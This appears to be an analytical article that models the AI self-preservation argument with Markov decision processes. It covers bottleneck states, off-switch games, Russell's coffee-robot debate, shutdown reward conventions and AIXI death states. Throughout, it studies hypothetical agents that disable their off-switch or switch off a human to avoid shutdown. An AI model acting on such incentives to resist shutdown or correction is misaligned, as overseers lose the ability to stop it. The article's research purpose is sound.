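# Continued operation as a bottleneck state in arguments for AI self-preservation

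## The claim that an agent must stay on, and the terms needed to test it

In AI safety, the self-preservation argument is the claim that an artificial agent with almost any goal about the future has a reason to keep itself running, because it can do nothing more for its goal once it is off. The argument is part of a wider thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring money and computing power. It depends on which actions lead where and on what the goal rewards, not on a survival instinct. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of choice over time, can represent both the effects of actions and the rewards. In MDP terms, the argument treats continued operation as a bottleneck, a state that every route to the goal must pass through. Whether operation is a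 bottleneck, and what follows if it is, both depend on the details of the model.

### The informal argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form. Omohundro (2008) starts from a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the ones it believes most likely to meet its goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on that paper, applies this to a robot that plays chess. A robot that is off plays no more games, so its own value system gives very low utility to any action that lets someone turn it off. The robot will therefore act strongly to prevent being turned off.

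Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces this to the conditional that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means that you play none, then you should try to stay on. The second condition is easy to overlook, but it depends on the robot's surroundings and could be false. Omohundro thinks the logic covers almost any simple goal. He sets aside "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems.

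The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more guarded claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He considers an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent could raise the probability of achieving that goal if it were still around later, which gives it a reason now to try to be around. Bostrom concludes that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, even agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would care about it "instrumentally to some degree". He also avoids Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a psychological tug. People have no drive to file a tax return, for example, even though filing one serves many human goals. Bostrom claims only that the agent's presence improves the odds of achieving the goal, not that the goal is out of reach without it.

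The best-known version of this claim comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some people think engineers can avoid the problem by leaving out human goals like self-preservation. Russell (2017) replied on a conference slide that death isn't bad in itself, but it is hard to fetch the coffee afterwards. The full passage appears in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and is reprinted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026). A machine sent for coffee will understand that it fails if someone switches it off first, so the errand creates, "as a necessary subgoal", the objective of disabling the off-switch. Russell extends the point to curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi, and "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer stresses the "more or less", because an agent whose goal is its own shutdown is an exception, and he explores giving advanced systems that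 goal as a failsafe.

Russell compresses the argument to three lines on a later lecture slide: the robot must fetch the coffee; it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead; therefore it must disable its off-switch. The conclusion depends on three things the slide leaves out: how much the coffee is worth to the robot, how much the robot would lose by tampering with the switch, and how likely anyone is to press it. A formal model needs a number for each.

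### States, actions and rewards

A person at home on a weekday evening can be at her desk, on the sofa, or asleep in bed. These are the *states* of a small MDP. Her *actions* at the desk or on the sofa are to stay there, move to the other, or go to bed. Here every action succeeds, but a fuller model would include *transition probabilities*, such as a one-in-ten chance that she falls asleep after sitting down on the sofa.

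The process is Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action. How she got to the sofa and how long she has sat there make no difference. If tiredness matters, the modeller has to include it by using separate states for "at the desk, fresh" and "at the desk, tired".

Unlike the other two states, bed leads only to itself within the one evening, whatever she chooses. A state like this is called *terminal*, or absorbing.

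A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, for example "at the desk, move to the sofa; on the sofa, stay". *Reward* is a number attached to each state, which the agent receives for every period it spends there. It need not involve pleasure. An MDP represents a goal such as having coffee on the table by giving positive reward to the states in which coffee is on the table.

The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 is worth 8 if it arrives now, 4 if it arrives one step from now, and 2 if it arrives two steps from now. The value of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

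### What an agent's options are

A simpler way to compute this sum is to count how often the policy visits each state, discounting later visits, then multiply each count by the state's reward and add the results. These discounted counts are the policy's *visit distribution*. For a state s, the count is f(s) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The value of the policy is then Σ f(s) · R(s), summed over all states.

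Suppose she starts at the desk, moves to the sofa and stays there, with γ = 0.5. The desk gets one visit, at time 0. The sofa gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which adds up to 1. Her nine policies produce only five different visit distributions from the desk, because the instruction for the sofa has no effect if she never sits on it. The last two columns of the table give the value of each distribution under two sets of rewards. Both sets have a reward of 3 for the desk and 2 for the sofa, but they differ in the reward for bed.

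| Course of the evening | Desk | Sofa | Bed | Value if bed pays 0 | Value if bed pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Alternate between desk and sofa | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Move to the sofa and stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One period on the sofa, then bed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Straight to bed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The visits in each row add up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ), so her choices change only how the visits are spread across states. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the set of visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there. This set covers every effect of the agent's choices that can matter when rewards depend only on states, because two policies with the same visit distribution have the same value whatever those rewards are.

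Turner and colleagues call an option dominated if no set of rewards makes it the single best course. Alternating between desk and sofa is dominated because its value is always a weighted average of the values of staying at the desk and settling on the sofa. Spending one period on the sofa and then going to bed is also dominated, because its value is a weighted average of the values of settling on the sofa and going straight to bed. Three options from the desk are not dominated: staying there, settling on the sofa, and going straight to bed. From bed there is only one option, a discounted total of two visits to bed, and every policy produces it.

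A terminal state ends an agent's options in this sense, which depends only on the map and not on reward. If bed gives a reward of 4, a person already in bed has a value of 8, more than anyone can get starting from the desk, even though the person in bed has fewer options than anyone else in the example. So the premise that shutdown destroys options does not by itself imply that shutdown is a loss.

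### Bottlenecks

The idea of a bottleneck state comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, a family of methods that break a long task into shorter ones. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that an agent can reuse and recombine solutions to subtasks, and that a subgoal that is easier to reach than the whole task will guide its exploration. But a badly chosen subgoal can slow learning or lock the agent into a poor policy. One way to find good subgoals automatically is to look for states that the agent cannot avoid.

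The usual example of a bottleneck is a doorway. If a single door joins two rooms, every path from one room to the other goes through it, so learning to reach the door is useful for every task in the far room. If the door is locked, every successful path also includes a moment when the agent holds the key. The agent can hold the key anywhere in the room, so this bottleneck is a set of states rather than a single state.

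A *bottleneck* is a state or set of states that every possible path from the start to a given target must enter. We can test for one by deleting the state or set from the map and checking whether any path to the target remains. For example, if a wall with one door separates the start from the target, that door is a bottleneck. If the wall has a second door, neither door is a bottleneck on its own, but the set of both doors is.

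*Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure* (Song, 2024) uses a looser notion of a bottleneck. It looks for states that only a few paths lead through, and finds them as sparsely populated regions in a learned map of the environment. This is good enough for planning but too weak to support "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which fails if even one path to the coffee avoids the supposed bottleneck. Song's example of a theme park entrance is still relevant. Visitors need a ticket to enter but not to leave, so the gate is a subgoal only on the way in. Whether a state is a bottleneck therefore depends on the start and the target.

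Turner and colleagues connect this work to the safety debate by crediting Menache and colleagues (2002) with a method that finds "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". Continued operation is an unusual bottleneck. An agent has to get through a doorway only once, and the door can then close behind it. An agent that is on already occupies an *operating state*, one in which its actions can affect what happens next, so every path to its goal trivially enters such a state. The self-preservation argument needs the stronger claim that the agent must remain in operating states until it has taken its last necessary action. After that, it no longer needs to stay on to reach its goal.

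### Four claims in one

A doorway is also a bottleneck for rooms that nobody has any reason to enter. The same gap between what a path requires and what an agent has reason to do runs through the informal argument, which joins four claims:

- The *reachability claim*: the goal comes about only if the agent stays on until its last necessary action.
- The *value claim*: by the agent's own reward, staying on is worth more than shutdown.
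- The *prevention claim*: it pays the agent to spend something on making shutdown less likely.
- The *generality claim*: the other claims hold for all goals, or for most.

None of these claims implies the next. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 2 for finishing a survey that no other machine can finish. The survey takes three more steps, and the machine loses 1 for each step it stays on. It can finish only by staying on, so the reachability claim holds. But the value claim fails, because shutdown is worth 0, while staying on to finish is worth 2 − 3 = −1 and idling loses 1 a step with no reward.

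Now suppose the remaining work is worth 5 in total and shutdown is still worth 0, so the value claim holds. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches the machine off before it has earned anything, and disabling the switch would reduce its total by 1. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it disables the switch, it gets 5 − 1 = 4, so it does better to leave the switch alone.

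Preventing shutdown can leave an agent worse off even when it takes no effort or resources. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose reward is whatever a human values, which the robot does not know for certain. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks the plan is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is then worth 4 on average and switching off is worth 0, so the robot does better by acting than by shutting down. But waiting is worth 7, because a human who knows what the plan is worth will allow a good one and stop a bad one. Bypassing the human therefore lowers the robot's expected reward by 3 compared with waiting, even though the game has no penalty for it. This result depends heavily on the human's judgement.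 The paper gives the exception of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

A robot that earns a reward of 10 for delivering coffee, but has an even chance of being shut down on the way, has an expected reward of 5. If it can disable its off switch by giving up 1 unit of reward, doing so raises its expected reward to 9. But if the same robot, in the same building, is instead rewarded for every period in which it is off, its best policy is to press the switch itself. An example with one reward function shows only which policy is best for that goal. A claim about most goals requires counting over reward functions, as Turner and colleagues do in their theorems.

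Russell's three-line argument moves directly from reachability to prevention. Bostrom argues that staying on has value for a wide range of goals, which does not depend on reachability. If an agent's presence raises the chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, it has some reason to stay on even though the goal might be achieved without it. An objection that finds a path around the bottleneck therefore answers Russell's argument but not Bostrom's, although the agent then gains less by staying on.

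The first step in testing the argument is to write down a model and check whether operation is a bottleneck in it. The next steps are to identify the reward after shutdown and then compare the time the goal needs with the time left before shutdown. Together, these show whether staying on is worth anything and whether it is worth giving something up for. A search for successors, meaning other agents or copies that would carry on the goal, may reveal a path that the first model left out. The discount factor and when the episode ends can change the size of every gain. These steps should come before asking how many goals lead to the same result and whether trained language models behave as the argument predicts.

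## Write down the model and test whether operation is a bottleneck

### The condition of the world and the condition of the agent

The bottleneck test involves deleting states from a map and checking whether any paths remain, so the map has to distinguish an agent that is on from one that is off. The simplest way is to define each state by pairing a condition of the world, such as "cup empty, robot in the kitchen", with "on" or "off". Each condition then appears twice, once in an operating state and once in a shutdown state, where the agent's actions have no effect.

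A map that records only the world may not be Markov. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small grid environments for testing learning agents, including one with an off-switch. To reach its goal, the agent has to cross an interruption cell, where the environment has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it and holding it in place until the end of the episode. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer path and stepping on a button.

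An agent in the interruption cell may be free to leave or permanently stuck, so its position alone does not determine what happens next. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes a version without this problem. Each state records both the agent's position and the condition of the button, and an interrupted agent moves into an extra cell, equivalent to the "off" label, where interruption is certain on every step.

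### The reachability test

The test starts from the agent's present state and a target, such as "coffee on the table". The target should be a condition of the world alone, so that it counts as reached whether the agent is on or off. We then delete every later state in which the agent is operating, except those where the target already holds. If a path to the target remains, the agent needs to take at most its present action. Otherwise, it has to be on for at least one more step.

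Research on automated planning uses a closely related concept, the landmark. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Facts that hold at the start are trivially landmarks. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) gives the example of an agent that moves across a grid from cell k2 to cell ba3. Every valid path goes through h3 and ba1, which are informative landmarks, and includes k2 only because the agent starts there.

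A robot that is on at the start passes through "on" just as trivially, even if its goal is to be off. The stronger requirement, that it stay on until its last necessary action, concerns the order of events. Hoffmann and colleagues capture this with a relation called a greedy necessary order, which holds between two facts if the earlier one must be true immediately before the later one first becomes true. Suppose "on" must hold immediately before "coffee on the table" first becomes true, and a robot that goes off never comes back on. The robot then has to stay on continuously until the step that delivers the coffee. The relation covers only the first delivery, so it doesn't determine whether the robot must stay on afterwards.

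Some targets are reached some time after the agent's last contribution. If only a robot can start a kettle, the robot has to be on for its last necessary action, pressing the switch. The water then boils whether or not the robot stays on. The modeller can also find this point by repeating the deletion test from each later state until a path to the target survives.

A simple graph search can run the test on any map that lists all its states. Planning problems usually describe states as combinations of facts, and the number of combinations grows so fast that a full list is impractical. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is then PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) uses a faster check. It removes every action that makes the candidate fact true, then tests whether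 a simplified version of the problem still has a solution. If it has none, the fact is a landmark. The usual simplification ignores the facts that actions make false, so a solution to the simplified problem doesn't show whether the fact is a landmark. This simplification would work poorly for studying shutdown, because it ignores the change from "on" to "not on".

### The robot model

A robot needs n working steps to finish an errand, and finishing pays a single reward of 1. In each step there is a probability q that someone switches it off, in which case it loses that step's work. Before working, it can spend one step on disabling the switch, but it runs the same risk during that step. Writing k for the number of working steps left, these are the possible moves:

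| Present state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| k steps left, on, switch works | Work | k − 1 steps left and still on, with probability 1 − q; otherwise k steps left and off |
| k steps left, on, switch works | Disable the switch | k steps left, on, switch disabled, with probability 1 − q; otherwise k steps left and off |
| k steps left, on, switch disabled | Work | k − 1 steps left and still on, for certain |
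| k steps left, off | Any | No change |

Suppose n = 10 and q = 0.05. If the robot goes straight to work, it finishes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If it disables the switch first, its chance of finishing rises to 95 per cent, but it finishes one step later. Whether the extra step is worth taking depends on the length of the job, the risk and the discount factor.

The reachability test doesn't use these numbers. When the errand has ten steps left, every move either keeps the robot on or turns it off with those ten steps unfinished. Removing the operating states leaves only the off state, and no path leads from there to a finished errand. The same holds for nine steps down to two. With one step left, the robot's next action can complete the errand, so a path remains.

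The robot can pass through each stage with the switch working or disabled, so the bottleneck at each stage is the pair of operating states, not either one alone. Disabling the switch is therefore not necessary for success, though it makes success more likely.

In the model, the risk of shutdown is fixed and doesn't depend on whether the robot is doing the right thing. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot can learn something about its plan from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, except when the human is perfectly rational. The errand robot takes its reward function for granted, since it has no doubt about what finishing is worth.

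### Russell's toy MDP and the 2019 debate

The robot model adapts one that Russell described in a 2019 Facebook thread, reproduced online as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in an opinion piece that intelligence does not by itself generate a drive to dominate. Russell replied with a toy MDP in which the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the optimal solution necessarily includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

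Russell's button and the robot's disabling action have the same effect on the map, since each removes the move from on to off. But "however small" holds only if the agent loses nothing by pressing the button. The errand robot has to use a step, and if the risk is small enough, it can lose more from the delay than it gains from the protection.

LeCun replied that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and its owner can turn it off. This is true of the errand as Russell described it, because a finished errand requires no more operating states, but whether it holds for other robots depends on how the designer writes the reward. If the robot is rewarded for every period in which coffee is on the table, and someone might knock over the cup, it still has a reason to stay on after the delivery.

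LeCun's other replies disputed the model rather than Russell's deduction. He thought that designers would put safeguards in the objective and keep a way of adding more, which would change the rewards. He also argued that even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would win if the two had similar computing resources. Both points reduce the chance that resistance succeeds. Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent risks retaliation if it attacks people, and that an omnipotent one could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

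Russell answered that he had claimed only that switching off the human is optimal in the MDP he defined. He added that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. This answers the point about the force field well, because a force field is a less violent way of preventing shutdown. It answers the point about retaliation less well, because a robot would do better not to resist if the penalty for resisting were high enough.

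The two sides also disagreed about whether people would build such a machine. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he treated this as ordinary correction of a bad objective. Russell took it as proof that people do put the wrong objective into powerful systems. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher who moderated much of the exchange, thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle misaligned objectives. He suggested LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

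Alexander Turner, whose theorems came out of the same dispute, wrote in a later *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have agreed on one environment and one set of beliefs about the agent's goals, then debated the probability that seeking power is optimal. Russell's example has only one goal, so it cannot give that probability.

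### How far shutdown limits the agent's visits

Visit distributions measure how much shutdown takes away. An agent that is shut down at step T is on at steps 0 to T − 1 at most, so its discounted visits to operating states total at most 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, discounted visits to all states total 100. If T = 10, at most 9.6 of these are to operating states, and at least 90.4 are to states in which the agent is off.

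Shutdown comes at a random time for the errand robot. If the switch keeps working and the risk stays at 5 per cent a step, the robot's expected visits to operating states are 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16.8 out of 100. If the robot disables the switch in its first step, its expected visits rise to about 95.

These totals limit what the agent can do while it is on, but they do not measure how much reward it loses by shutting off. The robot with a ten-step errand reaches the finished state at time 10. It gets no reward if it shuts off at step 10 and the whole reward if it shuts off at step 11, although its visits to operating states rise only from 9.6 to 10.5. Later visits add nothing to its reward.

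### A single sink or a world that runs on

The bound leaves open what happens during the 90.4 visits after shutdown. The simplest model sends every shutdown to one terminal state, often called a sink, which keeps no record of what the world was like when the agent was shut down. No path leads out of the sink, so the reachability claim is true by construction for any target outside it. For example, the robot cannot get coffee by way of shutdown, because every state in which it has coffee is outside the sink.

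The model can instead keep the world's part of the pair after shutdown and let it go on changing. Suppose the robot has already started a kettle that will boil in three steps, and the robot goes off one step from now. With γ = 0.99, only 1 of the 100 discounted visits is to an operating state, while γ³/(1 − γ), or about 97, are to states in which the water has boiled. After shutdown the robot can no longer affect anything, but its earlier action still determines where most of the visits go.

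The two models agree about some targets and disagree about others:

| Target and present situation | Reachable with a single sink, if the robot goes off next step? | Reachable with a world that runs on? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee on the table, ten working steps left | No | No |
| Water boiled, kettle not yet started | No | No |
| Water boiled, kettle already started | No | Yes |
| Robot off | Yes | Yes |

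Under the changed model, the robot in Russell's coffee example must still stay on, because it has to carry the cup to the table. With the kettle goal, it needs to stay on only until it has pressed the switch. Likewise, once it has posted a letter, planted a seed or scheduled a payment, it no longer needs to stay on, even though the result may arrive much later.

The right model depends on what counts after shutdown. A single sink is accurate if the reward stops when the agent does, as it would in a training run that ends on interruption. It is also harmless if nothing the agent can start would continue after shutdown. If the goal concerns the world and the world keeps changing, the modeller should keep the pairs. The reward in the off states is a separate choice, but a single sink restricts it by giving every shutdown the same reward.

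Shutdown need not be permanent either. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models a stop button that is either pushed or released. While the button is pushed, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with some probability, and otherwise its own policy. If that probability is 1, the agent's own choices have no effect, so it counts as shut down here. But its body may still be moving, perhaps to put the coffee down somewhere safe, and the agent regains control when someone releases the button.

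*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines a shutdown state as one the agent cannot escape. It also allows shutdown to be read as the end of one run, after which humans choose the next action and a new run can start. A state can therefore be inescapable within a run without ending the agent's work.

### Mistakes that produce a false bottleneck

The wording of a claim matters when an agent can be switched back on. The robot can still deliver the coffee if it is switched off for maintenance and restarted an hour later. It has to be on for the remaining steps, but not continuously. If the map has no move from off to on, it treats a delay as a permanent loss and so gives the robot a reason to resist maintenance that it may not have in the real situation. To check for this, the modeller can look for a path that passes through an off state, returns to an operating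 state and then reaches the target.

The wording of the target can also decide the result in advance. If the target is "the robot is standing at the table with the coffee ready" rather than "coffee on the table", and "standing" means that the robot is on, then no off state can satisfy it, even after a successful delivery. Some goals do concern the agent's own activity, as when a chess robot's goal is to play games itself. But if the goal is about coffee, the target should not include the robot's condition.

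The label "off" should be equally precise. *Human Control* (2023) separates an agent's decision to obey a shutdown instruction from shutdown itself, which it counts as complete only when any subagents have also shut down. An agent might obey and still leave a subagent running that it can't stop. If the map labels only the main machine as on or off, and leaves out its subagents or a colleague who could complete the task, it may be missing a path to the target.

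A more technical error is to run the test on a target that can't be reached in the first place. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that every fact is a landmark in a task with no solution, because there is no successful plan that omits it. If the coffee machine is broken, there is no path to coffee whether or not the operating states are deleted. The modeller should first confirm that the full map contains a path to the target.

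Maps built from experience have a related weakness because they omit routes that nobody has tried. *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that find subgoals automatically. Many of these build a graph from an agent's movements, and one method looks for states that recur in successful runs. If a robot was on during every successful run, that method could identify "on" as a subgoal even if half the errands would have finished with the robot off.

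A state can be useful to an agent without being unavoidable. Mesbah and colleagues tested their method on an agent in two rooms joined by a doorway. By the fortieth episode, the method had correctly picked out the doorway, and by the fiftieth it had also marked states along the best route to the goal. Those states may be good subgoals, but an agent can usually walk around them in an open room.

### A goal that staying on cannot reach

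Even in a careful map, continued operation is not a bottleneck for every goal. Conitzer stresses the exception where the goal is "robot off". The robot can still reach that goal if all later operating states are deleted, and staying on only postpones it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes a 2016 model in which an agent's rewards are negative everywhere except in an inescapable "death" state, where the reward is zero. An optimal agent that knows this environment goes to the death state.

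*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers both agents that prefer to stay on and agents that prefer to be shut down. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Suppose these choices lead to shutdown with probabilities of 30, 10 and 90 per cent respectively. If staying on is worth 4 and shutdown is worth 0, the expected values are 2.8, 3.6 and 0.4, so the agent tries to prevent shutdown. If staying on is worth −4 instead, the expected values are −2.8, −3.6 and −0.4, so the agent tries to press the button. The paper proves the general result for agents that care about these actions only for their effect on shutdown.

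A goal can also require a system to operate first and stop later. A robot that must deliver the coffee and then be off needs to operate until the delivery and stop afterwards.

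## Decide what the agent is paid after shutdown

A map shows which goals an agent can still reach after it is shut down, but not how much reward it gets there. The self-preservation argument usually rests on the assumption that shutdown cuts off all later reward. In an MDP, this is the modeller's choice rather than part of what "shutdown" means. Every state has a reward, including those in which the agent can do nothing, so testing the value claim requires choosing a reward for the off state.

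### Three ways to pay for shutdown

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually gets zero reward after shutdown. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard method, in which the agent enters an absorbing state when an episode ends and gets a reward of 0 there whatever it does. The same formula for total reward then covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Often the program has no explicit zero and just stops adding up rewards, which has the same effect.

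Turner and colleagues treat a terminal state like any other state. An agent in it receives the state's reward at every time step, and with discount factor γ these rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ) times the reward for one step. That reward can be positive, negative or zero.

Under a third convention, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that can either shut down or carry on. The paper assumes that the agent visits the shutdown state only once, so shutting down is worth γ · r, where r is that state's reward and γ discounts it for the step it takes to get there.

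These conventions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose γ = 0.9, the reward for staying on is 0.5 per step, and the reward for being off is 1. For simplicity, we count both values from the first step in which the agent is either on or off.

| What the shutdown state pays | Value of being off | Value of staying on | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | Staying on |
| 1 in every later step | 10 | 5 | Being off |
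| 1, once | 1 | 5 | Staying on |

If the agent receives the shutdown reward at every step, shutdown is better than continued operation whenever that reward is higher than the reward for a step of operation. If the agent receives it only once, it has to be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the reward for a step of operation, which is 10 times at γ = 0.9 and 100 times at γ = 0.99.

Both conventions are valid, and a modeller can convert one into the other. At γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 has the same value as a reward of 0.1 at every step forever. But the conversion depends on the discount factor, so two models that are equivalent at γ = 0.9 can differ at γ = 0.99. Swapping rewards between states, as in the theorems about most goals, can also make them differ.

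The right choice depends on what the reward stands for. Zero reward after shutdown suits a training run that ends on interruption, and a one-time reward suits a bonus for ending the run properly. If the goal is a condition of the world, the off states should give whatever reward that condition is worth. Suppose coffee on the table earns a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.9, and nobody will disturb the cup. Being off after the delivery is worth 10, the same as being on, while being off before the delivery is worth 0. A single sink state cannot have both values, so this goal needs more than one off state.

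The errand robot shows how much the convention can matter. With the same ten steps and 5 per cent risk as before, γ = 0.99 and no reward after shutdown, going straight to work is worth about 0.54 and disabling the switch first is worth about 0.85. Now suppose the robot also gets compensation if it shuts down before finishing the errand. If it gets this only once, the compensation must be about 0.93, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for finishing, to make leaving the switch alone equally good. If it gets the compensation at every step after shutdown, about 0.0093 per step is enough.

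### Why adding a constant can reverse the answer

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do. The agent's discounted visits always total 1/(1 − γ), so every policy's return changes by the same amount. At γ = 0.9 the total is 10, and subtracting 0.3 from every reward lowers every policy's return by 3.

This holds only if the subtraction includes the shutdown state and that state pays in every step. Otherwise, the agent can avoid part of the charge by going off. Take an agent that gets 0.2 a step for staying on and 0 for being off, and subtract 0.3 in different ways:

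| Reward while on | Reward while off | Value of staying on | Value of being off | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a step | 0 | 2 | 0 | Staying on |
| −0.1 a step | 0 | −1 | 0 | Being off |
| −0.1 a step | −0.3 a step | −1 | −3 | Staying on |
| −0.1 a step | −0.3, once | −1 | −0.3 | Being off |

With a reward of −0.3 per step in the off state, staying on keeps its original lead of 2. In the two rows where being off scores higher, the agent's work has become worse only relative to shutdown, not relative to other work it could do.

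A designer can cause this reversal by accident. A penalty of 0.3 per step is an ordinary way to make a robot hurry, but if the penalty stops when the robot shuts down, it also gives the robot a reason to shut down. A bonus of 0.3 per step rewards the robot for staying on, even if it does nothing useful.

Krakovna and Kramar's argument also depends on the sign of the rewards, which they assume are never negative. It compares a state the agent can visit repeatedly with a shutdown state it visits once. Repeated visits are an advantage only if the state's reward is positive. If the reward is −1, the agent does better to visit the state once than repeatedly.

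### Death states in universal AI

The zero reward can be present even when the model has no shutdown state. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a case in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next observations need not add up to 1. It might give a probability of 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other one, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

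Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. The agent chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so if no observation arrives, it cannot act again. They prove that every policy has the same value in this model as in one where the missing probability leads to an inescapable death state with a reward of 0. An agent can therefore behave as though death had a reward of 0 even if neither it nor its designer has represented death.

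The paper then considers an agent that knows its environment from the start. If its rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided some action has a value other than zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can, as in the earlier death-state example. Both results follow because death is worth exactly 0, which is the lowest possible value when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the highest when they run from −1 to 0. The agent's preference no longer reverses if the environment includes an explicit death state whose reward is shifted along with the others.

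These theorems cover only certain death, so they don't show that an agent with positive rewards will minimise its risk of dying. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a safe job gives a reward of 0.1 a step, for a discounted total of 1. A dangerous job gives a reward of 1 a step but carries a 40 per cent chance of death before each reward, so it is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 1.3. The agent should take the dangerous job even though death is the worst outcome it could have.

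AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can learn only from risks it survives. Suppose an agent starts out undecided between a safe world and one with a 5 per cent risk of death in each step. After it has survived 50 steps, its probability for the dangerous world has fallen from 50 to about 7 per cent, even if it is in the dangerous world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero on the course it actually follows. It may still believe that a different action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it has never jumped and so has no evidence that jumping is safe.

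"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent built this way would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to list forbidden acts. The paper calls the proposal tentative and warns that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. The agent's designers would need to give it a relatively safe way to end its own operation, which the paper considers a significant challenge. The paper also cautions that agents people can actually build may behave differently from the incomputable ones it studies.

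### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Researchers ran into the same problem in practice while training agents to imitate experts. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the agent has recordings of an expert but no reward function. A second program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. If D is the discriminator's output for a state and action, common choices of reward include −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log(D), which is never positive.

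Kostrikov and colleagues noticed that both reward functions implicitly assigned zero reward after the episode ended. Positive rewards therefore gave the agent a reason to prolong the episode, whether or not the expert did, and negative rewards gave it a reason to end the episode early.

The paper illustrates this with three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. Another route goes to the midpoint, returns to the start, and then follows the expert's route. A fully trained discriminator gives about 0.3 for moving to the midpoint, 0.477 for moving to the goal, and nothing for going back, which the expert never does. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. The route with the detour is worth about 1.06 because it collects the first reward twice. The paper uses base-10 logarithms for these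 rewards, but the base does not affect which route is worth more. With these rewards, the expert's route is worth more only if γ is below about 0.73.

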